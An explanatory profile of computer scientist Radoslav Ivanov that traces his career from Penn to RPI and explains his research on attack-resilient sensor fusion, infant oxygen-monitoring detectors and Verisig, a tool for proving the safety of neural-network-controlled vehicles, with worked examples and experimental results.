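# Radoslav Ivanov: Career and Research from the University of Pennsylvania to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute

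## Who is Radoslav Ivanov, and how did his career lead from Penn to Rensselaer?

Radoslav Ivanov is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. He works on ways to prove that autonomous vehicles, such as cars and unmanned aircraft, stay out of dangerous states even when a neural network steers them. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 2017 and stayed there as a postdoctoral fellow until the end of 2021. On his homepage, Ivanov places his research in "safe and secure autonomy" and divides it into design-time work, which analyses a machine before use, and run-time work, which checks it while it operates. He moved from mostly run-time work during his doctorate to mostly design-time work as a postdoctoral fellow.

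### The problem, on one small car

These machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include pacemakers, collision-avoidance systems and the one-tenth-scale model racing cars that Ivanov has worked with at every stage of his career. As a doctoral student, he was on a winning team in a race for such cars. As a postdoctoral fellow, he tried to prove one safe, as *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes. At RPI, he worked on the cars again in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025).

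The plant is the physical process that the software controls, here the car's motion along a hallway. Ivanov and colleagues describe that motion with four numbers: two for the car's position (x and y), one for its speed v, and one for its heading θ, the direction in which it points. With a constant throttle, their car's measured constants filled in and a small slip angle left out, the equations of motion come to

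dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 (2.4 − v),  dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

in metres and seconds, where δ is the steering angle. The third equation makes the speed climb towards 2.4 metres per second and level off there. The fourth governs turning, and 0.45 metres is the car's front-to-rear length in the model. At top speed, with the steering at its limit of 15 degrees, the car swings round by about 82 degrees a second. A wrong command that lasts half a second leaves it some 40 degrees off course.

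The car's only information about the hallway comes from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees, and each ray returns the distance to the first obstacle, up to 5 metres. A neural network controller turns these distances into a steering angle. Ivanov and colleagues trained theirs in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with a reward of 10 for each step without a crash and a penalty of 100 for a crash. This kind of training makes crashes rarer but doesn't guarantee how the car will behave in situations that never came up during training.

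The car and the network form a closed-loop system. Ten times a second, the network receives a scan and outputs a steering angle. The angle changes the car's path, and the car's new position changes the next scan. Errors can compound in this loop, so checking the network alone is not enough to establish whether the car is safe. Even if an engineer proved that small changes in a scan cause only small changes in steering, the car could still hit a wall after a series of slightly late turns.

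Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property from every allowed starting condition. In the racing-car study, the property is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of either wall. The allowed starting points span 20 centimetres in the middle of the hallway, and the run lasts seven seconds, long enough for the car to take one corner and get about halfway down the next stretch. Test drives cannot establish this property because there are infinitely many starting points and each drive tries only one.

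A proof must cover all the starting points at once, usually by computing reachable sets. The procedure Geng and colleagues describe starts with the set of initial states, computes for each later time step a set certain to contain every state the system could then occupy, and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state. For the car, seven seconds at ten commands a second is about seventy steps. Exact sets usually can't be computed. The car's model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with jumps between modes. For instance, a LiDAR ray can jump from one wall to the next as the car turns. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide every reachability question.

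Verification tools therefore compute sets that are somewhat too large. If the enlarged sets stay clear of the walls, the modelled car is safe. If one of them touches the forbidden strip, the result is inconclusive, because the car may really be able to get there or the overlap may come only from the enlargement. Much of the technical work in this field is about keeping the enlargement small. The proof also covers only the equations, and researchers need experiments to find out how closely a real car follows them.

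### From Colgate to Troy

Ivanov earned a B.A. from Colgate University in Hamilton, New York, in May 2011, with a double major in computer science and mathematical economics and the second-highest grades in his class. He spent the fall of 2009 as an investment banking intern at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. The following spring he was a teaching assistant in applied econometrics, having already assisted in two introductory computing courses, and that summer he worked as a Linux administrator at Colgate.

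By September 2012, Ivanov was a teaching assistant at Penn. His first refereed paper, published in 2013, was about using a record of a system's behaviour to determine which component caused a failure. He received his Ph.D. in computer and information science in August 2017. His dissertation, *Context-Aware Sensor Fusion for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ivanov, 2017), is about keeping machines safe when some of their sensors are faulty or controlled by an attacker. His medical work in these years included a detector for a dangerous lung condition in infants, which ran on a workstation in the operating rooms of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

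His postdoctoral fellowship started in the same month and department, under different advisers, and ran until December 2021. During the fellowship, his main subject shifted from the sensors to the controller. Several papers on his older interests, medical devices and secure data logging, still came out in 2018. The first paper on Verisig, his tool for proving safety properties of machines with neural network controllers, appeared in 2019.

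In January 2022 he moved to RPI as an assistant professor of computer science, and he has held that post since. RPI's faculty page, which lists his publications up to May 2026, gives the same title and adds an affiliation with Electrical, Computer, and Systems Engineering. His research there has extended to machines that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings, with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Air Force.

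### The PRECISE Center and the people he worked with

All four of Ivanov's official advisers at Penn belonged to the same research center, PRECISE (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering). Insup Lee, a professor of computer and information science, directs the center and, according to Penn Engineering, co-founded it in 2008. In *Welcome to PRECISE!*, Lee says its purpose is to bring together electrical systems engineers and computer scientists to study how machines interact with the physical world through their computing systems.

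A brochure from the PRECISE Center lists six areas of research: safe autonomy, medical systems, wireless industrial automation, cars, energy-efficient buildings and formal verification. It justifies this research by citing past failures. Between 1985 and 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration recorded nearly 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from failures of medical devices, and in 2010 manufacturers recalled 20.3 million vehicles in the United States, increasingly because of faulty software. Working on both cars and hospital equipment, as Ivanov did, was normal at the center.

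Lee and James Weimer supervised the dissertation. Lee co-wrote nine of the eleven journal papers on Ivanov's CV, and Weimer, who works on medical systems and cyber-physical security, co-wrote seven. Weimer worked with Ivanov in both halves of the Penn period, on the papers about sensor attacks and infants' lungs and on the main Verisig papers. He has since become an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, where he directs a laboratory for networked medical devices.

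The dissertation's title page lists Miroslav Pajic of Duke University only as a committee member, but in the acknowledgments Ivanov thanks him together with Lee and Weimer and calls him "my third advisor". Pajic and Lee were also Ivanov's only coauthors on two 2014 papers about combining sensor readings under attack, the earliest on the subject in Ivanov's CV. Pajic earned his own doctorate at Penn in 2012 and is now a full professor at Duke. In the acknowledgments, Ivanov also credits two younger colleagues with particular help, Junkil Park with experiments for the sensor fusion work and Nikolay Atanasov with the part on context, which uses clues from a machine's surroundings.

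Ivanov's postdoctoral advisers were Rajeev Alur and George Pappas. Pappas, a control engineer, had served on his dissertation committee and had been writing papers with him since 2015. Alur specializes in formal verification, and his first joint paper with Ivanov was the one that introduced Verisig. Given their fields, Alur probably contributed the verification and Pappas the control theory, though the author list doesn't show who did what.

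Oleg Sokolsky, a research professor at Penn, also served on the dissertation committee. He describes his main interest as the safety of real-time and cyber-physical systems. He co-wrote Ivanov's first paper in 2013 and was still a co-author in 2024, on a paper about how neural networks can express uncertainty, but he did not co-write the main Verisig papers.

Since moving to RPI, Ivanov has collaborated most closely with Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida, with whom he shares an NSF award. The two had already written a paper with Sokolsky and Lee in 2022. They are listed as joint supervisors on a 2025 paper whose lead authors are Yuang Geng from Florida and Thomas Waite from RPI.

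### Honours, teaching and service

The CV lists these main honours:

| Year | Honour | Awarding body or event |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Salutatorian (second in class) | Colgate University |
| 2015 | Best paper finalist, for early detection of lung shunts in infants | International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems (ICCPS) |
| 2016 | Best paper, for detecting attacks on sensors | International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems, Networks, and Applications |
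| 2016 | First place, F1/10 autonomous racing | Embedded Systems Week, Pittsburgh |
| 2019–20 | Best paper, for verifying systems with neural network controllers | *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* (TECS) |
| 2020 | Best tool finalist, for the racing-car study | International Conference on Hybrid Systems |
| 2025 | Outstanding Early Research Award | RPI School of Science |
| 2025 | Young Investigator Program award | Air Force Office of Scientific Research |

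The racing win came in a field of only five teams, according to Reuben's report from the University of New Mexico, *ECE LoboRacers Place 2nd at ESWEEK* (2017), although F1/10's *Autonomous Racing Competition Sponsor Information* (2016) mentions two dozen leading laboratories and institutions and cars that reach 40 miles per hour. This was the first F1/10 race, held on 1 and 2 October 2016, and the organisers gave competitors uniform hardware so that software would decide the result. Penn, the host team, beat New Mexico by five seconds. New Mexico had planned to map the track but ran short of time and instead used a simple program that kept the car centred between the walls.

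The journal prize covers 2019–20, but the CV dates the winning paper to 2021, and the authors didn't receive the award until Embedded Systems Week in October 2022, after Ivanov had left for RPI. The PRECISE Center's *PRECISE Team Wins ACM TECS Best Paper Award at ESWeek 2022* (2022) still includes him in the team, along with Taylor Carpenter, Weimer, Alur, Pappas and Lee.

Of Ivanov's two awards from 2025, the Air Force award is the more selective and the one from outside his own university. RPI (2025) announced it in July 2025, for research on autonomous systems that can recover from critical failures. The 2024 round had 48 recipients from 36 institutions and businesses, including Nikolai Matni of Penn, according to the PRECISE Center.

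Ivanov's courses at RPI are closely related to his research. He taught Safe Autonomy in the spring of 2022, 2023 and 2025 and Reinforcement Learning every fall from 2023 to 2025. He has also taught machine learning for autonomous systems and a general course on the foundations of computer science. From 2023 to 2025 he co-chaired the ICCPS artifact evaluation committee, which checks the software and data behind the conference's papers. He has reviewed proposals for the NSF since 2024 and sits on program committees in artificial intelligence, robot learning, control and formal methods, including those for AAAI and FMCAD 2026. From spring 2020 to fall 2021 he served on a committee at Penn that handled reports of Covid-19 safety concerns.

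## What did his doctoral research do about sensors that fail or are attacked?

In his dissertation, Ivanov looked for a way to tell whether a machine is safe when some of its sensors may report anything. His examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which wrong speed readings combined with an inadequate crew response, and a yacht that went off course because of false GPS signals.

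Ivanov's doctoral research assumes that only sensors fail or come under attack, while the motors and everything else behave as modelled, and that fewer than half of the sensors are wrong at once. It avoids three assumptions, at least one of which most fault detection methods rely on: that engineers have recordings of earlier faults, that the machine starts in a known good state, or that engineers know what kind of fault to expect. He limits the problem to sensors because a machine often has several that can measure the same thing, which is not true of its motors. His test vehicle, a heavy ground robot called the LandShark, can work out its speed from five sensors: two wheel encoders, GPS, a camera and an inertial unit. Limiting the problem to sensors excludes attacks on control software such as the Stuxnet virus, which he lists among the threats to these machines.

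### From five readings to one interval

Ivanov turns each reading into an interval that contains every value the true speed could have if the sensor meets its specified accuracy. He avoids probabilities here because he wants a worst-case guarantee, which a wrong assumption about how the errors are distributed could undermine.

Sensor fusion then combines the intervals into one. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) used this kind of fusion to handle broken sensors in process control programs, and Ivanov applied it to sensors under attack. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The fusion interval runs from the smallest point that lies in at least n − f intervals to the largest, so it includes the true value.

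For example, five speed readings might be the intervals [9, 11], [9.5, 10.5], [10, 12], [9.8, 10.2] and [14, 16], the last of which is false. Four intervals overlap from 10 to 10.2, three overlap from 9.8 to 10 and from 10.2 to 10.5, and no more than two overlap anywhere else.

- With f = 1, a point must lie in four intervals, and the result is [10, 10.2].
- With f = 2, three are enough, and the result is [9.8, 10.5].

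The false reading has no effect on either result. A plain average of the five midpoints would be 11.2, which is outside three of the four correct intervals. Allowing for a second false sensor widens the result, which can affect safety decisions. If the speed limit were 10.4, the machine would certainly be within it under f = 1 but would have to raise an alarm under f = 2.

If f is less than a third of n, the fusion interval is no wider than some correct interval. If f is less than half of n, it is no wider than some interval, which may be a false one. If f is half of n or more, an attacker can make it arbitrarily wide. With five sensors and f = 3, for instance, a point needs to lie in only two intervals, so two false sensors that agree on a speed of 100 can stretch the fusion interval that far. Ivanov often says that at least half of the sensors must work, but his formal condition is a strict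 majority, because two false readings out of four are already too many.

### Regions and past readings

Describing a system's state often takes more than one number. GPS gives both position and speed, and a camera's position estimate may be less precise at some speeds than at others. Ivanov therefore extended the method from intervals to polyhedra, which are flat-sided regions in any number of dimensions. The algorithm finds the overlap of every group of n − f regions, then takes the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that covers all the overlaps. He proved that no smaller convex region is certain to contain the true state. However, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and the limits on the size of the result are weaker than for intervals. For example, with f = 1, four triangles that each cover a different half of the same square can produce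 the whole square, twice the size of any single reading.

Past readings can shrink the result. If a sensor gave [9.8, 10.2] a moment ago and the speed can change by at most 0.1 between readings, the speed must now be in [9.7, 10.3]. A new reading of [10.1, 10.5] from the same sensor narrows to [10.1, 10.3]. If the new reading doesn't overlap [9.7, 10.3], the sensor was wrong at least once. Ivanov compared five ways of using past readings and recommended this one, which he proved never gives a larger region than fusion without past readings. In simulations of a LandShark moving at 10 miles per hour, with an attack that shifted one sensor's readings by 1 mile per hour, the gain was clearest when the attacked sensor was a wheel encoder, the most precise type on board.

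### The order in which sensors transmit

In many vehicles, the sensors share one communication line, where every device can read every message. Each sensor transmits in a fixed time slot. An attacker who controls a sensor with a late slot can read the other measurements, then send the false interval that most widens the fusion interval. To avoid detection, the attacker must make the false interval overlap the fusion interval. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* describes such an attacker's goals and constraints. The true speed stays inside the fusion interval, but the extra width can make a safe vehicle appear unsafe and cause unnecessary emergency stops.

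Attackers gain the most by taking over precise sensors. Ivanov proved that an attacker who controls only the least precise sensors, those with the widest intervals, cannot make the worst case worse than it is without an attack. He then compared an Ascending schedule, in which the most precise sensor transmits first, with a Descending one, in which it transmits last. Under Ascending, an attacker who controls a precise sensor must send a false reading before seeing the wide intervals.

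Neither schedule is better for every set of readings, so Ivanov compared the average width of the fusion interval over possible readings and attacked sensors, in systems of three to five sensors. With sensor intervals 5, 11 and 17 wide and one attacked sensor, the average was 10.77 under Ascending and 13.58 under Descending. With widths of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 and two attacked sensors, the averages were 6.71 and 10.32. Ascending was never worse on average in the systems he tried, though he notes that this doesn't prove it is better for all systems. The order made little difference when the sensors were about equally precise.

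He also simulated three LandSharks driving in a line at 10 miles per hour, with an alarm if the fusion interval extended below 9.5 or above 10.5. Every alarm was false, because the vehicles always stayed within those limits. Under the Descending schedule, false alarms for excessive speed occurred in 15.29% of runs, and using past readings reduced this to 2.98%. Under the Ascending schedule there were none, with or without past readings.

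On the real robot, Ivanov used GPS and the two encoders and attacked the right encoder, which had the middle slot in the schedule. When the attacker chose each false interval to maximise the expected width of the fusion interval, that width averaged 0.399 metres per second under the Ascending schedule and 0.652 under Descending. With a cruder attack that added a constant offset, the averages were 0.395 and 0.483. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* combines the schedule with past readings and reports that the two together are more precise.

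### Brief faults and lasting attacks

The guarantee so far assumes that every sensor not under attack gives a correct interval. But real sensors can fail briefly. GPS loses its signal in a tunnel, and wheels slipping on snow make the encoders read too high a speed. All the sensors could be wrong at the same moment, and the guarantee would then fail.

Ivanov therefore allows each sensor at most e wrong readings in any window of w readings. When the manufacturer doesn't supply these figures, he gets them from recordings by narrowing the sensor's interval until the number of wrong readings starts to rise steeply. He drove the LandShark on grass, asphalt and snow for about four minutes, which gave 2,400 readings per sensor. The GPS needed an error bound of 0.48 metres per second to cover the true speed every time, but a bound of 0.19 was enough if 10 wrong readings in 200 were allowed.

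The allowances also limit how often fusion can go wrong. An algorithm computes E, the largest possible number of rounds in a window of W in which more than f sensors are wrong. Ivanov then carries the last W fusion intervals forward to the present and fuses them as if they were W sensors with at most E wrong. This is guaranteed to work as long as E is less than half of W. On the LandShark, with f = 1 and a window of 200, E was 41, and the highest count in 17 test runs was 27. With f = 0 and a window of 100, E was 57, too high for the guarantee. The final interval also widens as the assumed drift in speed grows. With f = 1 and the 200-reading window, it averaged 0.334 metres per second wide when he assumed that the speed drifted by at most 0.001 per step, and 0.673 when he allowed 0.005.

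The same allowances help to separate lapses from attacks. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017), Park, Ivanov and colleagues compare sensors in pairs. If two sensors' intervals don't overlap, at least one of them is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when a pair has more of these mismatches within a window than its two allowances combined, because at least one sensor must then have exceeded its own allowance. For the LandShark's GPS (10 in 200) and left encoder (36 in 200), the alarm requires more than 46 mismatches in 20 seconds. If the allowances are right, the detector never raises a false alarm.

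Ivanov tested the detector on recorded drives and added the attacks to the data afterwards. The constant attack raised one sensor's speed reading by 0.8 metres per second, and the random attack raised it by between 0 and 0.8. The greedy attack used whichever false reading widened the fusion interval most. The basic check in the table uses intervals so wide that no reading in the training data counted as wrong.

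| Detector | False alarms | Constant attack detected | Random attack detected | Greedy attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 0.06% | 62.74% | 4.91% | 0% |
| Pairs, window of 10 | 0.64% | 99.74% | 36.10% | 0.48% |
| Pairs, window of 50 | 0% | 100% | 93.30% | 0% |
| Pairs, window of 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With longer windows, the detectors caught nearly everything except the greedy attack, against which Ivanov found they did no better than chance. An attacker with enough information can therefore stay hidden. But as long as most of the readings are correct, such an attacker can only widen the fusion interval, which still contains the true speed.

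### Recognised buildings as extra sensors

Ordinary sensors can't provide a guarantee by themselves if most of them may be under attack. Ivanov therefore adds what he calls context measurements, which are yes-or-no facts about the surroundings. If a camera recognises a particular building, for example, the robot must be somewhere in the area from which that building is visible. The fusion algorithm can treat this area as another sensor's reading. A robot with only a GPS receiver has no protection against a false GPS reading, but if it also recognises two buildings correctly, only one of its three readings is wrong.

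The majority rule still applies, but to a larger group of sensors. The algorithm uses only positive detections, because not seeing a building shows only that the robot is somewhere outside a region, which doesn't bound its position. Counting each building separately is a weakness if one camera recognises all of them, because an attacker who controls that camera can falsify every detection at once.

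Ivanov tested the idea only in simulation. A LandShark robot had to drive north past a wall before turning east, while an attacker shifted its GPS readings gradually enough to escape standard detectors. The robot's usual position estimate wrongly placed it past the wall, so it turned too early and crashed. The fusion region that took the buildings into account always contained the true position and showed that the robot had not yet cleared the wall.

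Context also improves ordinary estimates when nobody is attacking, and here Ivanov does use probabilities. For a threshold alarm, he models the chance of a detection in state x as Φ(bx + a), where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and the constants a and b set where and how steeply it rises. Each alarm, or its absence, changes the probabilities of the possible states. The new distribution is no longer an exact bell curve, so his context-aware filter replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance before processing the next measurement.

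### Oxygen in the operating room

Ivanov applied this filter to children undergoing lung surgery. Anaesthetists need to know how much oxygen is in the arteries, but measuring it directly means drawing blood and waiting for the analysis. Oxygen travels in the blood in two forms, and the total content is

content = 1.34 × saturation × haemoglobin + 0.003 × pressure

where saturation is the fraction of haemoglobin's binding sites that hold oxygen, and pressure is that of the dissolved oxygen in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). With 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre, full saturation and a pressure of 200, the two terms are 16.08 and 0.6. A clip on the finger measures saturation continuously, but saturation stays near 100% until the pressure has already fallen a long way. The pressure would therefore give an earlier warning, and this is what the filter estimates.

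Models of oxygen in the body depend on quantities such as metabolic rate, which differ from child to child and can't readily be measured during surgery. Ivanov used average values for these and corrected the estimate with yes-or-no facts. For example, a saturation below 99% implies that the oxygen content is below about 15.9 millilitres per decilitre. Others came from changes in the air supplied to the lungs. He tested the filter on 51 operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, using the first blood sample in each to start the filter and the later ones to check it. The average error was 51.7 mmHg, against 63.3 for an earlier method. This is an improvement but still a rough estimate, since the true values were mostly between 200 and 400. Ivanov calls errors of 100 mmHg significant.

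*Early Detection of Critical Pulmonary Shunts in Infants* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector for pulmonary shunts. In a shunt, one lung receives no fresh air because a breathing tube has slipped or the surgeon has closed off that lung on purpose. Infants have little oxygen in reserve, and oxygen readings from the finger lag behind the level in the arteries, so the detector looks for earlier signs in the patient's exhaled carbon dioxide.

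Their parameter-invariant detector uses a test statistic that doesn't depend on each infant's unknown quantities, so they didn't need to estimate them. In a simple case, subtracting one reading from another removes an unknown constant baseline. The detector compares how well recent readings fit a shunt with how well they fit normal breathing. Because the unknown quantities don't affect the statistic, the designers can set nearly the same false alarm rate for every patient. That matters in operating rooms, where staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them.

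The 2015 test used records from 198 infants. In 26 operations of a type that requires one-lung ventilation, the detector predicted 81% of the critical drops in oxygen, on average about 65 seconds before the finger reading fell. In 172 open operations, where both lungs usually stay in use, it gave 2.15 false alarms an hour. In *Prediction of Critical Pulmonary Shunts in Infants* (2016), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues extended the method to handle missing and bad readings and tested it on nearly twice as many patients. The new version detected about 85% of the drops in 61 patients, with an average warning of 90 seconds, and gave 0.95 false alarms an hour in 314 patients without a shunt. The researchers present it as a supplement to the finger reading.

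After his doctorate, Ivanov returned to false alarms in a 2018 paper with Weimer and Lee that added contextual information to this kind of detector. Machine settings, for instance, can indicate that a device is not properly attached to the patient and that its readings are unreliable. According to the paper's abstract, using such information reduced false alarms by about 20%, both in simulation and on patient data.

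## How does Verisig prove that a neural network controls a machine safely?

Ivanov's verification tool, Verisig, takes a hybrid system model of the plant, the trained network, the safety property and a set of starting states. It rewrites the network as another hybrid system so that an existing program can compute reachable sets for the plant and network together. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Verisig* and presented it at a conference in Montreal in 2019.

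### Why a check of the network alone is not enough

Several tools could already prove facts about a network in isolation, such as that inputs in one range always give outputs in another. Most of them handled networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces, which a solver can search. Most plants aren't piecewise linear. The racing car's equations, for instance, multiply speed by the cosine of the heading.

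An engineer would also have to know which rule about inputs and outputs makes the whole machine safe. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine can change its speed by at most 0.0015 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car must first back up the left-hand hill to gain momentum. A rule that the car should always accelerate towards the goal would rule out every good controller. Whether a command is right depends on what happens over the next hundred or so steps. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) compare finding such a rule to finding a loop invariant, which is often the hardest part of a proof. A loop invariant is a condition that stays true on every pass through a program's loop.

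### Turning a network into equations of motion

Verisig was designed for networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies σ to the sum. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its height:

σ′ = σ(1 − σ)

This is a differential equation, like those for the car, except that x is not time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add an artificial time t and define g(t, x) = σ(tx). At t = 0, g is 0.5 for every x. It then follows

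dg/dt = x g(1 − g)

and at t = 1 it equals σ(x). A program can therefore find a neuron's output by starting at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of time. The same approach works for another common function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose slope is 1 − tanh².

Each layer of the network becomes one mode of a hybrid system. When the system enters a mode, it stores each neuron's weighted sum as x and sets each g to 0.5. The neurons' values then follow their equations until t = 1, when the system jumps to the next layer and uses the new values as inputs. The plant's clock is paused while this artificial time t runs. After the last layer, the plant receives the command and moves until the next command is due.

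Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons:

u = 3σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

where x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The first neuron's weighted sum lies between 0.9 and 1.4, and the second's between 0.9 and 1.5. After one unit of artificial time, the first neuron is between 0.7109 and 0.8022 and the second between 0.7109 and 0.8176. The command u therefore lies between about 5.69 and 6.49.

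These bounds are exact because all the weights are positive, so both neurons are lowest at the same inputs and highest at the same inputs. If the 5 were −5, bounding each neuron separately would put u between −1.96 and −1.15. The true range would be −1.76 to −1.35, about half as wide, because the neurons share their inputs and one can't be at its highest while the other is at its lowest.

Verisig passes the combined hybrid system to Flow*, a program that limits this kind of error with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval that together enclose a function. The polynomial keeps x₁ and x₂ as variables, so it still shows that both neurons depend on them.

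### Which questions an algorithm can always settle

Ivanov and colleagues also studied whether an algorithm could always settle such questions about a network, given enough time. They proved that one can for networks with one hidden layer, if each input has a known range and certain exponentials of the network's constants are rational numbers. Their proof replaces the exponentials with new variables, which leaves only polynomial conditions that a procedure found by Alfred Tarski can decide. This replacement fails for networks with more layers, because exponentials appear inside other exponentials. An algorithm can still settle the questions for those networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true.

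These results cover only the network. For the complete closed loop, Flow* is not guaranteed to give an answer. Ivanov and colleagues chose it over dReach, a tool with stronger theoretical guarantees, because dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables.

### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Verisig's first test in the 2019 experiments was Mountain Car. The car earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² at every step, where the command u lies between −1 and 1. Researchers usually consider the problem solved if the average reward over 100 runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons.

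The researchers split the starting positions into 13 pieces, because the network behaves very differently from different starts and a single reachable set would have grown too large. Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, which cover −0.59 to −0.40, in 8 to 24 minutes each, but could not prove it for the last. When the researchers ran the car from −0.6, the reward was 88, so the property was false there. They suspected that training had included too few starts from that end of the range.

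The other test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to follow a planned path between obstacles. For starting positions up to 5 centimetres off the plan in each horizontal direction, Verisig proved that the drone stays within 0.32 metres of the plan, which is close enough to avoid the obstacles. The range of starting positions was split into 16 pieces, and each took 11 to 59 minutes to verify. The proof was harder than the one for Mountain Car because the network chooses among eight fixed commands. Whenever a reachable set contains states that lead to different commands, Verisig has to follow each command separately, and the number of branches can multiply at every step.

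Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with mixed-integer programming, which can handle only the network, not the machine it controls. Their version enclosed each sigmoid between straight lines, using about 100 pieces and a yes-or-no variable for each piece. It was faster than Verisig on small networks and on wide ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

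### Replacing the artificial motion with polynomials

Following every neuron through artificial time is slow. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, the journal article that won the best paper award, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) approximate each neuron directly with a Taylor model. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's weighted sum z lies between 0.9 and 1.4. Over that range, the polynomial

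0.7595 + 0.1827(z − 1.15) − 0.0474(z − 1.15)²

differs from σ(z) by less than 0.0002. Taylor's theorem provides a guaranteed bound on the error, and the program carries both polynomial and bound into the next layer.

The new version was about ten times faster. Most Mountain Car pieces took half a minute instead of more than ten. In a cruise control problem, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The time per piece for that problem fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes.

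### The racing car in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues' 2020 racing-car study tested the original Verisig on a harder problem and compared its proofs with real driving. Verisig could handle about 40 of the LiDAR's 1,081 rays. With 41 rays, a starting piece only 2 millimetres wide took more than three hours on average, and with 61 rays no proof finished within the ten-hour limit. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the running time. Most of the time went to the rays, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates another branch to check.

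Ivanov and colleagues then drove a real car with twelve controllers that used 21 rays, ten times each in two versions of the hallway. In one they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, which can make a wall invisible to LiDAR. Grouping their results by how the proofs went gives this picture:

| Result of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
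|---|---|---|---|
| Proved in 5-millimetre pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved only in 2-millimetre pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in the covered hallway. But controllers without a proof did just as well there, so the results support only the weaker conclusion that the model was fairly accurate in that hallway. In the unchanged hallway, one controller with a proof crashed in all ten runs. The need for smaller pieces was a better warning sign, because it suggests that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. However, the training method may explain the difference. All six controllers trained with an algorithm called TD3 were safe in nine of ten runs in the unchanged hallway, including one on which the verification software itself had crashed.

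The researchers produced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. They could not train a controller that handled the missing rays.

### Verisig 2.0

Errors in a reachable set grow partly because of the wrapping effect. If the possible states form a thin diagonal strip, the smallest upright box around the strip contains many states that the machine can't reach, and the next step starts from all of them. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues reduced this effect with two techniques from earlier work on differential equations. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates at each layer so that the box fits the set more closely. When a Taylor model's error interval becomes too large, shrink wrapping replaces the model with one that has no error interval but covers a slightly larger set. The set then grows more slowly. The program can also process the neurons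 of a layer in parallel.

Verisig 2.0 proved the property for 16 of the 17 tested combinations of network and problem, while the previous version proved it for 11. The table shows some of the running times in seconds, including those of ReachNN*, a rival tool that samples the network's outputs and fits polynomials to them.

| Problem | Previous Verisig | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | ReachNN* |
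|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 21 rays | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 | not applicable |
| B5, sigmoid network | 1,063 | 196 | 51 | 31 |
| Tora, sigmoid network | 136 | 83 | 50 | 13,402 |
| Mountain Car, 16 neurons per layer | 33 | 52 | 48 | not applicable |
| Mountain Car, 200 neurons per layer | no proof | 4,311 | 1,241 | not applicable |

Ivanov and colleagues report speedups of up to 21-fold over the previous version, on B5, and 268-fold over ReachNN*, on Tora. Both figures use 40 cores; on one core, they would be about 5-fold and 161-fold. Verification of the racing car was about 14 times faster even on one core, so most of that speedup came from better mathematics rather than extra cores.

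### Any track built from five kinds of segment

A seven-second proof covers the racing car's drive around one corner. To cover whole tracks, Ivanov worked with Alur's group on a compositional method, which verifies each part separately and then proves that the parts fit together. The tracks consist of straight segments and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each kind of segment has a set of car states called an entry region and another called an exit region. Verisig must prove that the car gets from every state in the entry region to the exit region without hitting a wall. The exit region must also lead into the entry region of whatever segment comes next. If both conditions hold, the car can safely drive any sequence of these segments, however long.

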